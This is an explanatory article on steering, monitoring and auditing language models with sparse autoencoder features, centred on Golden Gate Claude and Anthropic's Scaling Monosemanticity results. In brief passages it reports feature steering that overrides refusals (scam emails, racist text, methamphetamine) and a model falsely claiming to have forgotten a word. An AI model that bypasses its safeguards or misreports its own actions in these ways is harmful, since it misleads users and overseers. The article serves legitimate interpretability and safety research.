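# Steering, monitoring and auditing language models with sparse autoencoder features

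## Background: sparse autoencoder features and two approaches to interpretability

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that rewrites a language model's internal activity as a sum of a few active units, called features, drawn from a set that can number in the millions. Many features respond to something a person can name, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, bugs in computer code or sycophantic praise, so they can be given short labels. Researchers steer a model by turning a feature up or down, as Anthropic did in 2024 with Golden Gate Claude, a chatbot that kept returning to the bridge. They monitor for kinds of content by watching which features are active. They also use features to audit models, searching for objectives that nobody wanted the models to have.

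SAEs come out of bottom-up interpretability, a research programme that tries to understand neural networks by taking them apart and tracing how the parts interact. Top-down interpretability instead starts from a concept, such as honesty, and looks for whatever inside the model tracks or controls it. Steering, monitoring and auditing with SAE features don't fit neatly into either programme. The features come from taking the network apart, but someone can steer with one without knowing how the parts interact. Whether the results support bottom-up interpretability, support top-down interpretability, or count against dividing the field this way depends on the details of how the methods work.

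### Activations and the residual stream

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It holds a vector (a list of numbers) for each token, and each layer updates that vector. The model uses the final vector to predict the next token. Here, an activation is the vector the model computes at one layer for one token.

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which keep a vector for each token and update it by addition. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this vector the "residual stream". It starts as the token's embedding, a vector that represents the token. Each layer applies a linear map to the stream, computes an output from the result, and adds that output to the stream. At any depth, the stream is therefore the sum of the embedding and the outputs of all earlier layers, and whatever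 one layer adds stays unless a later layer removes it.

Steering works because, when a researcher adds a vector halfway through the model, the later layers process it just as they process the contributions of earlier layers.

The stream also has far fewer dimensions than there are neurons writing to it. It has hundreds of dimensions in a small model and up to tens of thousands in a large one, but a single MLP layer (the kind of transformer layer that contains neurons; the other kind, attention, moves information between tokens) typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. Elhage and colleagues calculate that by layer 25 of a 50-layer model, the number of neurons that have already written to the stream is about 100 times its number of dimensions. The individual coordinates also have no special status. One could rotate the whole space, rotate the matrices that read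 from and write to it to match, and the model would behave exactly as before. A researcher who wants to know what an activation contains therefore has to find informative directions in the space, since there is no particular reason for individual coordinates to be informative.

### Concepts as directions, and superposition

Individual neurons are poor units for understanding a language model because a single neuron can be "polysemantic", meaning that it responds to several unrelated kinds of text. Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* gives the example of a neuron in a small model that is active on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

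The linear representation hypothesis uses a different unit, the direction in activation space. It holds that a concept corresponds to a direction and that several concepts combine by addition. If $\mathbf{u}_1, \mathbf{u}_2, \dots$ are the directions and $a_1, a_2, \dots$ measure how strongly each concept is present, the activation is $a_1\mathbf{u}_1 + a_2\mathbf{u}_2 + \dots$. The familiar evidence comes from word embeddings, where the vector for "king" minus "man" plus "woman" is close to the vector for "queen". It is less clear how widely the hypothesis holds. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, distinguish a weak version, that some concepts are directions, from a strong version, that all of them are. The weak version has a good deal of support, including the fact that steering works, but the strong version is false for at least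 some models.

Another problem is that a model with a few thousand dimensions surely represents more than a few thousand concepts, but a space of $n$ dimensions has room for only $n$ directions at right angles to each other. The proposed explanation is superposition, in which the model gives concepts directions that are almost perpendicular. The number of such directions grows exponentially with $n$. This causes interference, meaning that when one concept is present, others register as faintly present. Interference stays low as long as concepts are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most inputs, because overlapping concepts then seldom occur together.

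In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) showed this in tiny networks trained to store five artificial input properties, of unequal importance, in two dimensions. When the properties were present most of the time, the network kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. At 80% sparsity it stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90% it stored all five, arranged as a regular pentagon. Neighbouring corners are 72 degrees apart, so a property present at strength 1 reads as about 0.31 on each neighbour and about −0.81 on the remaining two. The network's final step turns negative numbers into zero, which removes the −0.81 but leaves the 0.31 as interference.

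These are toy networks, and the researchers thought it very unclear what carries over to real ones. But there was already a hint from a real vision network, InceptionV1. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) had found a neuron in it that detects cars from windows above and wheels below. In the next layer, the network spreads the car information over several neurons that mostly detect dogs.

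### How a sparse autoencoder works

If each activation is a sum of a few directions from a large unknown set, an SAE is meant to recover that set from many activations. Researchers run the language model on a large body of text, without changing the model, and collect the activations at one layer. They then train the SAE to reconstruct each activation from a small number of units. They don't specify which concepts to look for, and the method needs "only unlabelled model activations" (*Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, 2023).

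The version below is the one that Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, applied to Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. Let $\mathbf{x}$ be an activation with $D$ numbers, and let the SAE have $F$ features, with $F$ much larger than $D$. The encoder computes how active each feature is:

$$f_i(\mathbf{x}) = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(\mathbf{w}^{enc}_i \cdot \mathbf{x} + b^{enc}_i\right)$$

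The dot product measures how far $\mathbf{x}$ points along the encoder vector $\mathbf{w}^{enc}_i$. The bias $b^{enc}_i$ shifts the threshold, and the ReLU function replaces any negative result with zero, so that the feature is simply off. The decoder then rebuilds the activation:

$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{b}^{dec} + \sum_{i=1}^{F} f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

Here $\mathbf{d}_i$ is the feature direction, the vector that feature $i$ contributes when it is active, and $\mathbf{b}^{dec}$ is a constant offset. Training adjusts all these weights to make a loss as small as possible on average. For a single activation the loss is

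$$L(\mathbf{x}) = \lVert \hat{\mathbf{x}} - \mathbf{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_{i=1}^{F} \lVert \mathbf{d}_i \rVert \, f_i(\mathbf{x})$$

The term on the left is the reconstruction error, which training minimizes so that the SAE preserves as much of the activation as possible. The sum on the right is the sparsity penalty. It increases with the strength of each active feature, which encourages the SAE to reconstruct each activation from few features. The coefficient $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty relative to the error. The penalty multiplies each $f_i$ by the length of $\mathbf{d}_i$ because training could otherwise shrink every $f_i$ and lengthen every $\mathbf{d}_i$ to match, which would lower the penalty without changing the reconstruction. Later SAEs often use other methods to keep most features at zero, but the encoder and decoder are much the same.

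This loss does not measure whether features are meaningful or how the language model later uses the activation. Researchers hope that understandable features will emerge as a by-product of sparsity.

In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) extracted interpretable features from a one-layer transformer, decomposing a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features. Templeton and colleagues later trained three sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on the residual stream at the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. Fewer than 300 features were active on an average token, and the reconstructed activations accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the originals. In the largest SAE, about 65% of the features never activated on a sample of ten million tokens. The features also didn't cover everything the model knew. It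 could list every London borough, but the researchers found features for only about 60% of them. A later section covers the dispute over whether features are real parts of the model or a convenient redescription of it.

### What a feature label describes

The features of a trained SAE are numbered but not labelled. Researchers usually label a feature by searching a body of text for the passages that activate it most and identifying what they have in common. A person can do this, or a language model can do it for millions of features. Templeton and colleagues displayed examples from the 20 texts that activated each feature most. To test four of their labels, they had another model, Claude 3 Opus, rate how well roughly 1,000 activating examples per feature matched the proposed description. Examples with strong activations matched well, but those with weak activations matched less well. For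 instance, the bridge feature also activated faintly on other San Francisco landmarks.

This measures what the researchers call specificity, which is whether the concept is present when the feature is active. It does not measure whether the feature is active whenever the concept is present, which they found harder to quantify. It also does not show how the feature affects the model's output.

Their study of one feature shows the difference between what activates a feature and what the feature causes. The feature was active on a misspelt variable name in Python code ("rihgt") and on similar bugs in C and Scheme. It also activated on division by zero, but not on typos in English prose, so "code error" is a good label for what activates it. But as the researchers point out, a feature with no influence on behaviour could activate in the same way. The only evidence about causes comes from runs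 in which they clamped the feature, meaning that they set its activation to a chosen value while the model ran. When they clamped it to a high value on correct code, the model produced an error message for a bug that did not exist. When they clamped it to a large negative value on buggy code, the model predicted the output that the code would have given without the bug.

What activates a feature can differ from what the feature does to the model's output, because each feature has two vectors. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, stress that these vectors have different roles. The encoder vector reads from the residual stream and determines when the feature is active. The decoder vector, or feature direction, is added back into the stream. A label drawn from activating examples describes what the encoder vector responds to. To study the decoder vector's effect,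 Liu and Deng compute which output tokens a feature direction makes more likely and check whether the top tokens form a coherent group, such as "cold", "frozen" and "freezer". In two sizes of Google's Gemma 2 model, about a quarter of features passed this test.

That share depends on thresholds Liu and Deng chose, and a feature that fails may still do something else, such as changing which tokens the next layer attends to. But features that pass do have the predicted effects. Liu and Deng switched off passing features on the prompts that activated them most, and compared the result with switching off a failing feature of matched size at the same position. In 88% to 100% of pairs, depending on the model and layer, switching off the passing feature changed the score of its associated token more.

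Labels based on a feature's top examples can be unreliable even as descriptions of what activates the feature. Sharkey and colleagues review work in which annotators assigned dramatically different meanings to the same direction in BERT, an older language model, depending on which dataset supplied the examples. Other work they cite found plausible explanations for arbitrarily chosen directions, as people easily see a theme in twenty passages. Labels can also mislead safety researchers, because a feature labeled "deception" may be active because the model is reading about deception. Templeton and colleagues warn against inferring more than that from the existence of such a feature.

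### Linear probes and dense steering vectors

Researchers who already know which concept they care about have simpler tools, and these are the ones that SAE features have to beat.

A linear probe is a classifier that takes raw activations as input. To build one, a researcher collects texts, labels each as containing the concept or not, records the activations, and fits a weight vector $\mathbf{w}$ and a constant $b$ so that

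$$p(\mathbf{x}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{x} + b)}}$$

is close to 1 for the positive examples and close to 0 for the rest. The weight vector is itself a direction in activation space, so a probe that works has located the concept in roughly the sense of the linear representation hypothesis. An SAE probe is the same kind of classifier with feature activations as its inputs in place of $\mathbf{x}$, often only a few of them.

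Sharkey and colleagues describe two weaknesses of probes. First, probes find only concepts that someone thought of beforehand and defined well enough to label. Second, they detect correlation rather than causation. A probe can succeed on information that is present in the activation but that the model never uses, so a high score does not show that the information affects the model's behavior. The same objection applies to feature labels.

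A dense steering vector is a direction for changing behaviour, computed without an SAE from two contrasting sets of examples. Let $A^+$ be the activations from examples that show the behaviour and $A^-$ those from examples that do not. The simplest recipe is the difference of means:

$$\mathbf{v} = \frac{1}{|A^+|}\sum_{\mathbf{x}\in A^+}\mathbf{x} \;-\; \frac{1}{|A^-|}\sum_{\mathbf{x}\in A^-}\mathbf{x}$$

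Averaging tends to cancel random variation within each set, leaving the systematic differences between them. To steer, the researcher replaces the activation $\mathbf{x}$ with $\mathbf{x} + \alpha\mathbf{v}$ while the model runs, where $\alpha$ sets the strength and a negative $\alpha$ suppresses the behaviour. The quality of $\mathbf{v}$ depends on the contrast between the sets. If the honest examples are also longer or more formal, $\mathbf{v}$ will include length and formality. Such a vector is called "dense" because an SAE would generally represent it as a mixture of many features.

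Steering with an SAE feature can use the same operation, adding $\mathbf{d}_i$ instead of $\mathbf{v}$. The two methods differ in where the vector comes from and what the researcher knows about it.

### Bottom-up interpretability: the circuits programme

Olah and colleagues gave the best-known statement of the bottom-up programme. They made three deliberately speculative claims: that features are the fundamental units of neural networks, that weights connect features into circuits, and that similar features and circuits form in different networks. They were writing before SAEs were used on language models, and they used "feature" to mean a neuron or a direction in the network itself, and "circuit" to mean a set of such features and the weighted connections between them. They compared this approach to cell biology and asked what would happen if people were willing to spend thousands of hours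 tracing every neuron and its connections.

The worked example is a family of neurons in InceptionV1 that seem to detect curves, each at its own orientation. The researchers offered seven arguments that they really do. Four concern what activates the neurons:

- images optimised to activate them contain curves;
- so do the natural photographs that activate them most;
- synthetic curves activate them at the expected orientation;
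- rotating a photograph passes the response from one neuron to the next in the family.

The remaining three concern the circuit. The weights leading into a curve detector form a readable algorithm, in which earlier, cruder curve detectors excite it where they line up along the curve and inhibit it where they have the opposite orientation. The neurons that take it as input detect things made of curves, such as circles and spirals. When the researchers set all the weights by hand according to their account, the result behaved much like the original. They regarded such claims as falsifiable, because someone who understands a circuit should be able to predict how editing its weights will change its behavior.

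The aim is similar for language models, and Elhage and colleagues compare it to turning a compiled program back into readable source code. Sharkey and colleagues break the work into three steps: decomposing the network, describing what each component does, and validating the descriptions. SAEs are used for the first step. Bottom-up interpretability means explaining behaviour by splitting the model into parts and then tracing how they interact.

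### Top-down interpretability: representation engineering

In *Representation Engineering*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023) proposed a top-down approach to interpretability. They drew on a contrast in neuroscience, where one school explains thought by connections between individual neurons and another by patterns of activity across populations of neurons. They argued that circuits research resembles the first school and has struggled with complex phenomena. Their alternative "places representations, rather than neurons or circuits, at the center of analysis". It starts from a chosen concept or behaviour and finds the internal direction that tracks or controls it.

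In their basic procedure, the researcher first writes a prompt template that makes the concept relevant, for example by asking the model how much truthfulness a given statement contains, and fills it with 5 to 128 stimuli. The researcher then records the activations, by default at the last token, and fits a linear model to them. They list difference of means as one option, but they mostly took differences between pairs of activations and used principal component analysis to find the direction along which those differences vary most. The result is a "reading vector". Its dot product with a new activation gives a score for monitoring, and adding or subtracting the vector steers the model.

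Zou and colleagues tested the truthfulness direction on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Llama-2-Chat 70B had 29.9% accuracy under the standard scoring method, which takes the answer the model assigns the highest probability. Choosing answers by the truthfulness direction raised accuracy to between 65.9% and 69.8%, depending on the stimuli used to find the direction. Asking the model to rate each answer's truthfulness in words reached 59.2%, so much of the gain did not require the direction. They also report that a small fraction of runs can perform poorly when the few stimuli share a superficial property and the analysis picks up that property instead.

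"Representation Engineering" distinguishes four kinds of experiment for testing whether a direction represents a concept. Correlation experiments check whether the direction predicts the concept. Manipulation experiments stimulate or suppress the direction and look for an effect. Termination experiments remove it and measure what the model loses, which tests whether it is necessary. Recovery experiments remove it completely and then put it back, which tests whether it is sufficient. The paper mainly reports correlation and manipulation experiments. None of the four kinds requires knowing which earlier components produce the direction or which later ones use it.

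Zou and colleagues associate top-down work with "decomposition", because it breaks a large problem into smaller ones, and bottom-up work with "composition", because it assembles an account of the whole from small mechanisms. In the SAE literature, however, "decomposition" means splitting activations into features, which is a bottom-up step. Sharkey and colleagues avoid this ambiguity by describing one approach as identifying the roles of network components and the other as identifying components for given roles. They count both as mechanistic interpretability. Zou and colleagues do not make that claim, but they accept that the two approaches can overlap and want research on both.

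### Four questions for sorting a method

The labels "bottom-up" and "top-down" each combine several properties that need not go together. For example, a method can take its units from a decomposition and then choose among them by concept, or start from a concept and then trace a mechanism. The four questions below separate these properties. The questions are a working tool for the sections that follow, not an established test, and neither programme proposed them.

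1. Where does its unit come from?
2. How does the researcher choose the unit for a task?
3. How does the researcher validate the use?
4. Does the use depend on knowing the mechanism?

The two standard cases give clearly different answers.

| Question | Curve circuit (Olah and colleagues) | Truthfulness direction (Zou and colleagues) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Source of the unit | The network's own neurons | Activations on stimuli written for the concept |
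| Choice of the unit | Inspection of neurons, then of their connections | Fixed in advance by the concept |
| Validation | Activating images, readable weights, a hand-built replacement | Prediction accuracy, then effects of adding or removing the direction |
| Dependence on mechanism | Yes, the mechanism is the result | No |

The code error feature fits neither approach exactly. Its direction came from an SAE trained without labels for code or errors. Templeton and colleagues then searched the features active on programming text and chose this one based on what activated it. They validated it by clamping it and reading the model's output, which is a manipulation experiment in Zou and colleagues' sense. The clamping worked without any account of which parts of the model activate the feature or which later parts use its output.

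## Steering with one feature: how Golden Gate Claude worked

Golden Gate Claude used the same kind of intervention as the code error experiment, but Anthropic left it running and let the public talk to the model. On 23 May 2024, two days after Templeton and colleagues published *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Anthropic put a modified Claude 3 Sonnet on its website for 24 hours. The only difference from the ordinary chatbot was that a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge stayed strongly active whatever the conversation was about.

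Anthropic's announcement, *Golden Gate Claude* (2024), gives some typical replies from the model. When asked how to spend $10, it recommended driving across the Golden Gate Bridge and paying the toll. When asked for a love story, it wrote about a car that couldn't wait to cross the bridge on a foggy day. Willison (2024) saved a recipe with instructions to wipe away any fog and pour warm chocolate over the bridge. A notice warned users not to expect "reasonable" responses.

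Anthropic changed the model's activations while the model ran. The company stressed that it had not used either of the usual ways of changing a chatbot. It had not added a system prompt (instructions attached to every input) telling the model to play a bridge, or fine-tuned the model, which would have changed its weights through further training.

### The sparse autoencoders behind the demo

The bridge feature came from the largest of the three SAEs that Templeton and colleagues trained. In the table, a dead feature is one that never activated on their sample of text.

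| SAE | Features | Dead | Live features, roughly |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1M | 1,048,576 | 2% | 1.0 million |
| 4M | 4,194,304 | 35% | 2.7 million |
| 34M | 33,554,432 | 65% | 12 million |

Making the SAE 32 times larger gave only about 11 times as many live features. The reconstructions also miss up to 35% of the variance in the activations, and the clamping procedure has to account for that remainder.

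The researchers chose the middle layer because they expected it to hold abstract concepts, and the residual stream partly because its smaller size meant training took less compute. They also suspected that a model often spreads one concept across several layers. An SAE trained on the residual stream can capture the parts added up to the middle layer together, but not those added by later layers.

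The training data included none of the chat-formatted conversations on which Anthropic fine-tunes Claude and no images, but the bridge feature still responds to pictures of the bridge. The researchers also gave the model the first sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article in Chinese, Japanese, Korean, Russian, Vietnamese and Greek. In each language the bridge feature had the highest average activation of all the features, so it isn't tied to the English name.

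### Clamping, step by step

While the model runs, the SAE encodes the activation $\mathbf{x}$ at the middle layer and computes a reconstruction $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$. The reconstruction is never exact, so Templeton and colleagues write the activation as a sum of two parts:

$$\mathbf{x} = \hat{\mathbf{x}} + \mathbf{e}$$

The error $\mathbf{e}$ is whatever the SAE failed to reconstruct. Suppose the bridge feature has activation $f$ and direction $\mathbf{d}$, so that it contributes $f\mathbf{d}$ to the reconstruction. Clamping it to a value $c$ replaces that contribution with $c\,\mathbf{d}$ and leaves all the other features as they were:

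$$\hat{\mathbf{x}}' = \hat{\mathbf{x}} - f\mathbf{d} + c\,\mathbf{d} = \hat{\mathbf{x}} + (c - f)\,\mathbf{d}$$

The researchers then add the original error back:

$$\mathbf{x}' = \hat{\mathbf{x}}' + \mathbf{e} = \mathbf{x} + (c - f)\,\mathbf{d}$$

The later layers receive $\mathbf{x}'$ in place of $\mathbf{x}$. This happens at every token position, in the prompt as well as in the reply.

Keeping the error isolates the effect of one feature. If the researchers had passed on only the reconstruction, the model would have lost up to 35% of the variance at that layer, and any change in its behaviour might have come from that loss. With the error kept, setting $c = f$ changes nothing. The other features and the error also drop out of the final formula, so the SAE supplies only the direction $\mathbf{d}$ and the current activation $f$.

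Take a made-up activation with three dimensions, $\mathbf{x} = (1, 2, -1)$, and a feature with direction $\mathbf{d} = (0.6, 0.8, 0)$, which has length 1. Let the feature's activation on this token be $f = 0.5$, and let the largest activation it reached on the SAE's training data be 4. Templeton and colleagues state clamping values as multiples of that maximum, so "10×" means $c = 40$. Then

$$\mathbf{x}' = (1, 2, -1) + 39.5 \times (0.6, 0.8, 0) = (24.7, 33.6, -1)$$

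The last coordinate stays the same because $\mathbf{d}$ has no component there. Clamping increases the activation's length from about 2.4 to about 41.7, nearly all of it along $\mathbf{d}$. The proportions will differ in a real activation, which has thousands of dimensions, but a 10× clamp always sets the feature to ten times its highest value in the training data.

When the feature is inactive, $f = 0$ and the formula becomes

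$$\mathbf{x}' = \mathbf{x} + c\,\mathbf{d}$$

This is the same operation as steering with a dense vector, $\mathbf{x} + \alpha\mathbf{v}$, where $\mathbf{v}$ is now the feature direction. The bridge feature is inactive on most text, so on most tokens Golden Gate Claude worked by adding an ordinary steering vector. The newsletter Understanding AI also described the demo as adding a bridge vector to Claude's internal representation of every word.

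Clamping sets the feature to a fixed level, whereas adding a vector adds the same amount regardless of the feature's current value. The two methods therefore differ where the feature is already active, but not by much at this strength, because $c - f$ lies between 9 and 10 times the maximum as long as $f$ stays within the range seen in training. The difference matters more at low settings. Clamping a feature to zero removes it where it is active and does nothing elsewhere, which adding a fixed vector cannot do. Researchers can also clamp a feature to a negative value, which the encoder never outputs, to push the activation in the opposite direction.

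So anyone who had obtained $\mathbf{d}$ another way could have built nearly the same demo without running an SAE. The steering operation itself is no reason to credit bottom-up over top-down interpretability, and if the SAE deserves credit, it is for finding $\mathbf{d}$.

The strength that worked varied by feature, and finding it took some trial and error. Templeton and colleagues typically got interesting results only by setting a feature to a value outside its normal range. They suspect this is because they changed one feature at a time, while in ordinary text several related features would be active together. They mostly tried values between −10 and 10 times the feature's normal maximum. At around 100 times the maximum, in either direction, the model typically broke down and might repeat one token indefinitely.

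Anthropic's researchers report a setting of 10× for the bridge feature, at which the model began to identify itself as the bridge. The demo may well have used the same setting, but Anthropic announced only that it had turned the feature up, without giving a number. Anthropic illustrated the effect by asking the model "what is your physical form?" The ordinary model answers that it has none. With the feature amplified, the model called itself "the iconic bridge itself", according to VentureBeat's *Anthropic tricked Claude into thinking it was the Golden Gate Bridge*.

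### What other features did

Steering can change more than what a model talks about. Templeton and colleagues also used it to change how the model reads code, how it treats the user and whether it refuses requests.

| Feature | Setting | Prompt | Ordinary reply | Steered reply |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Transit infrastructure | 5× | Best way to reach a shop down the street | Walk | Walk across the bridge |
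| Addition | 5× | Output of a function that multiplies 1 by 2 | 2 | 3, explaining that the function adds |
| Unsafe code | 5× | A C program that copies a string | Correct code | Memory one byte too short, and never freed |
| Sycophantic praise | 5× | User claims to have coined "Stop and smell the roses" | The saying is old | The user is an unmatched genius |
| Scam emails | 10× | Write an email asking someone for money | Refusal | An urgent request for $1,000,000 |
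| Dialogue and assistants | −2× | Who are you? | An AI made by Anthropic | A person who is here to help |

The addition feature is the most informative of these. In ordinary code, it was active on a function that adds and on a function that does no arithmetic itself but calls one that adds. It stayed off when the called function multiplied instead. The feature therefore depends on what the code does, at least in these examples, and clamping it changed what the model said the code does.

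The researchers got a third result with the code error feature, besides the invented error message and the ignored bug. When they clamped the feature to −5× on the faulty function and appended the marker that Python displays when it is ready for a new line, the model rewrote the function with the misspelling corrected. They call this result delicate because it depends on details of the prompt, but they take it as a sign that the feature is deeply connected to the model's understanding of bugs.

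Clamping one feature doesn't always control the model's output completely. When Templeton and colleagues clamped a feature for hatred and slurs to 20×, the model alternated between writing racist text and condemning itself for it. Its training against such text apparently still had some effect. The researchers add that the result does not mean the model would normally write racist text, because they were forcing it to do something it had been trained to resist.

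In the example closest to a safety application, steering corrected a false claim by the model. The researchers gave the model a word and asked it to forget it. Without steering, the model claimed to have done so, although a transformer can't forget a word that is still in the text it is processing. Among the features active just before the reply, the researchers found one for internal conflicts and dilemmas. When they clamped it to 2×, the model repeated the word and explained that it could not actually forget it. Clamping a different feature, for openness and honesty, also produced an accurate answer.

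Someone working top-down would probably have thought of honesty first. The conflict feature is more interesting because it turned up in the activations without anyone proposing it, and Templeton and colleagues cite it as something they might not have predicted. The experiment doesn't show that the model was torn about lying, since the feature's label comes from texts in which people describe dilemmas. The researchers also tried only one simple prompt, so it remains open whether the feature usually accompanies untruthful replies, or whether turning it up would usually correct them.

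Steering with single features also works outside Anthropic. Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, repeated the basic experiments on Llama 3.1, an open model with 8 billion parameters, using public SAEs with about 32,000 features per layer. The ordinary model continued "My favorite drink is" with a margarita. When they amplified a coffee feature from layer 18, it continued with coffee. Given a sentence about a Brazilian crop served at Swedish breakfasts, the ordinary model completed it with Arabica coffee. When they suppressed the feature, the model described a generic health product instead. They also found that steering was fragile, as the next section discusses.

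### Finding the feature

Nobody can read through millions of features, so the researchers needed ways to search. The simplest was to run one prompt and see which features were most active on a chosen token. On the word "Bridge" in "The Golden Gate Bridge", the top five were:

- the Golden Gate Bridge feature;
- a feature for the word "bridge" in several languages;
- a feature for phrases containing "Golden Gate";
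- a feature for the word "Bridge" in the names of particular bridges;
- a feature for the names of landmarks such as Machu Picchu.

Labels written by a language model made such lists quick to read. Choosing among the five still takes some judgement, because all of them relate to the bridge.

A single prompt also activates features for punctuation, syntax and particular words. To filter these out, Templeton and colleagues kept only the features that were active on every prompt containing the concept, and discarded any that were also active on prompts without it. This was especially important with images, since some features are active on almost any image. After the researchers removed the features active on a picture of Taylor Swift, the bridge feature ranked first for a picture of the bridge. For some topics they had Claude write the prompts, such as examples of AIs pretending to be good.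 For the unsafe code feature, they fitted a linear classifier to feature activations on a small dataset of secure and vulnerable code to see which features separated the two.

Zou and colleagues' top-down procedure also starts with contrasting examples, from which they compute a new direction. Templeton and colleagues use such examples only to select from directions that the SAE has already learned. In both cases, the researcher begins with a concept and looks for a direction that represents it.

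These searches go by what activates a feature, which is a poor guide to what affects the output. Templeton and colleagues therefore also ranked features by attribution, an estimate of each feature's effect on the choice between two possible next tokens. Let $\mathbf{g}$ be the gradient of the difference between the two tokens' scores with respect to the activation. Turning feature $i$ off changes the activation by $-f_i\mathbf{d}_i$, so the difference should fall by roughly

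$$a_i = f_i\,(\mathbf{g} \cdot \mathbf{d}_i)$$

In one prompt, the researchers asked for the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball, and they compared the scores of "Sacramento" and "Albany". Turning off the features for Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Lakers had the largest effects, and these are plausible steps towards the answer. Several of them would have been hard to find by activation strength, since the Lakers feature was only the 70th most active on the prompt and the California feature the 97th. On two prompts that the researchers analysed in full, attribution had a correlation of about 0.8 with the measured effect of turning features off, compared with 0.12 for activation strength.

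The researchers describe the Bryant prompt as somewhat cherry-picked, and on some other prompts the method turned up no interesting intermediate steps. Still, this part of the paper comes closest to showing how the model normally uses its features, because they keep their natural values until the researchers switch them off. The bridge experiment instead sets a feature to a value that the model never produced.

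### Would a simpler direction have worked?

If a few contrasting prompts are enough to find a feature, they might also be enough to compute a steering vector without an SAE. Templeton and colleagues tried this in seven cases where feature steering had worked and one or two positive and negative examples had been enough to find the feature. They took the middle-layer activations at the last token of each example, computed the difference between the positive and negative means, and added multiples of it to the model's activations. They tuned the multiple by hand, raising it when nothing happened and lowering it when the output became nonsense.

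The few-shot vector steered about as well as the feature in two cases, gender bias and agreement. Only the feature worked in the other five, which were secrecy, sycophancy, code errors, self-improving AI and making methamphetamine. The researchers also looked at the texts that most strongly activated few-shot vectors, but could not interpret any of the vectors.

The decomposition used for clamping suggests why. With one positive example $\mathbf{x}^+$ and one negative example $\mathbf{x}^-$, the few-shot vector is

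$$\mathbf{v} = \mathbf{x}^+ - \mathbf{x}^- = \sum_i \left(f_i(\mathbf{x}^+) - f_i(\mathbf{x}^-)\right)\mathbf{d}_i + (\mathbf{e}^+ - \mathbf{e}^-)$$

The sum includes every feature on which the two texts differ, even those unrelated to the concept. With up to 300 features active on an average token, that could be several hundred directions. Steering with one feature keeps only that feature's term and drops the other terms and the errors. With many examples, the irrelevant terms would tend to average out, so the advantage of using a single feature should shrink.

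Feature steering's record of five wins, two draws and no losses is weaker evidence for SAEs than it sounds. The researchers picked the seven cases from those where feature steering had already succeeded, so the comparison could not include a case where only the few-shot vector worked. They judged the outputs by eye and did not search the scaling factors systematically. The SAE had also been trained on a vast number of unlabelled activations, while the few-shot vector was made from only a handful of examples. Templeton and colleagues acknowledge most of this, and point out that in most applications people can collect more examples, in which case vectors made without features may do as well or better.

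Scaling Monosemanticity argues that the main advantage of SAEs is in finding directions. An SAE only has to be trained once, and afterwards finding a direction takes a prompt or two instead of a new dataset for each concept. An SAE can also turn up concepts that nobody thought to look for, like the conflict feature. Neither advantage implies that a feature steers better than a well-made dense vector for the same concept.

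### What the bridge experiment is evidence for

Golden Gate Claude is good evidence that the feature's direction has the effect its label predicts. The researchers had labelled the feature using only the texts that activate it. They then added its direction in conversations where the feature would have been inactive, and the model talked about the bridge. It could have talked about something else or produced nonsense. Templeton and colleagues go further and call such results compelling evidence that their interpretations match how the model uses the features.

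That step is harder to justify. Where $f = 0$, the steered activation is $\mathbf{x} + c\,\mathbf{d}$, which doesn't depend on the encoder. The demo therefore tested the direction and revealed almost nothing about when the feature is active, or what the model does with it at ordinary strength. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a 2024 critique, notes that by the researchers' automated ratings, a typical text that activates the bridge feature is irrelevant to the bridge. The label fits only at very high activations, which the critic estimates by eye from a graph to be under 10% of cases. A monitor that raised an alarm whenever the feature was active at all would therefore give mostly false alarms.

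Templeton and colleagues anticipated part of this critique. They think very weak activations mean little, and note that the strongest ones affect behaviour most. A reader of the critique similarly pointed out that removing small activations harms a model's predictions less than removing large ones, while granting that the small ones do matter. This seems right to me for steering, which uses the feature at high strength anyway, but it doesn't explain what the weak activations are for.

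Steering can also expose a wrong label. Ronge and colleagues examined a feature in layer 29 of Llama 3.1 with the automatic label "references to coffee". The feature responds to the token "coff", so it was active on both "coffee" and "coffin". They gave the model a sentence about five people at a funeral lowering something into the ground, and it wrote about a coffin. When they suppressed the feature, the model used other words instead, such as "casket". A test with prompts about drinks might well have seemed to confirm the label. Similarly, the bridge demo shows that the direction brings up the bridge, but it doesn't rule out other effects that nobody looked for.

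The demo also does not show that steering with features is useful. Templeton and colleagues wanted to establish that features have the causal effects they expected, not to improve steering or test it rigorously against other methods. They write that their work shows only that many features seem plausibly useful for safety, not that any actually are. A system prompt could also make a chatbot bring up a bridge, and the demo included no comparison of the two methods. Five months later, Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) described the original experiments as qualitative and measured steering's effects on social bias and its side effects.

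## Choosing a feature and its strength: gains and side effects

Steering with a feature means choosing one out of millions and deciding how much to increase its activation. In its October 2024 study, Anthropic tried a range of strengths for 29 features related to social bias and political ideology, all from the same SAE as the bridge feature.

The researchers tested the steered models on four sets of multiple-choice questions. BBQ measures nine kinds of social bias, and the other bias test has questions about the model's stance on abortion and immigration. MMLU covers many academic subjects and PubMedQA covers medical research, so a lower score on either means steering has damaged the model.

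Steering factors between −5 and 5 did little harm to MMLU accuracy, but accuracy fell steeply outside that range. The researchers called this range the "sweet spot" and were surprised that it was the same for all 29 features. If these factors are on the same scale as in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, the bridge feature's 10× setting is well outside it.

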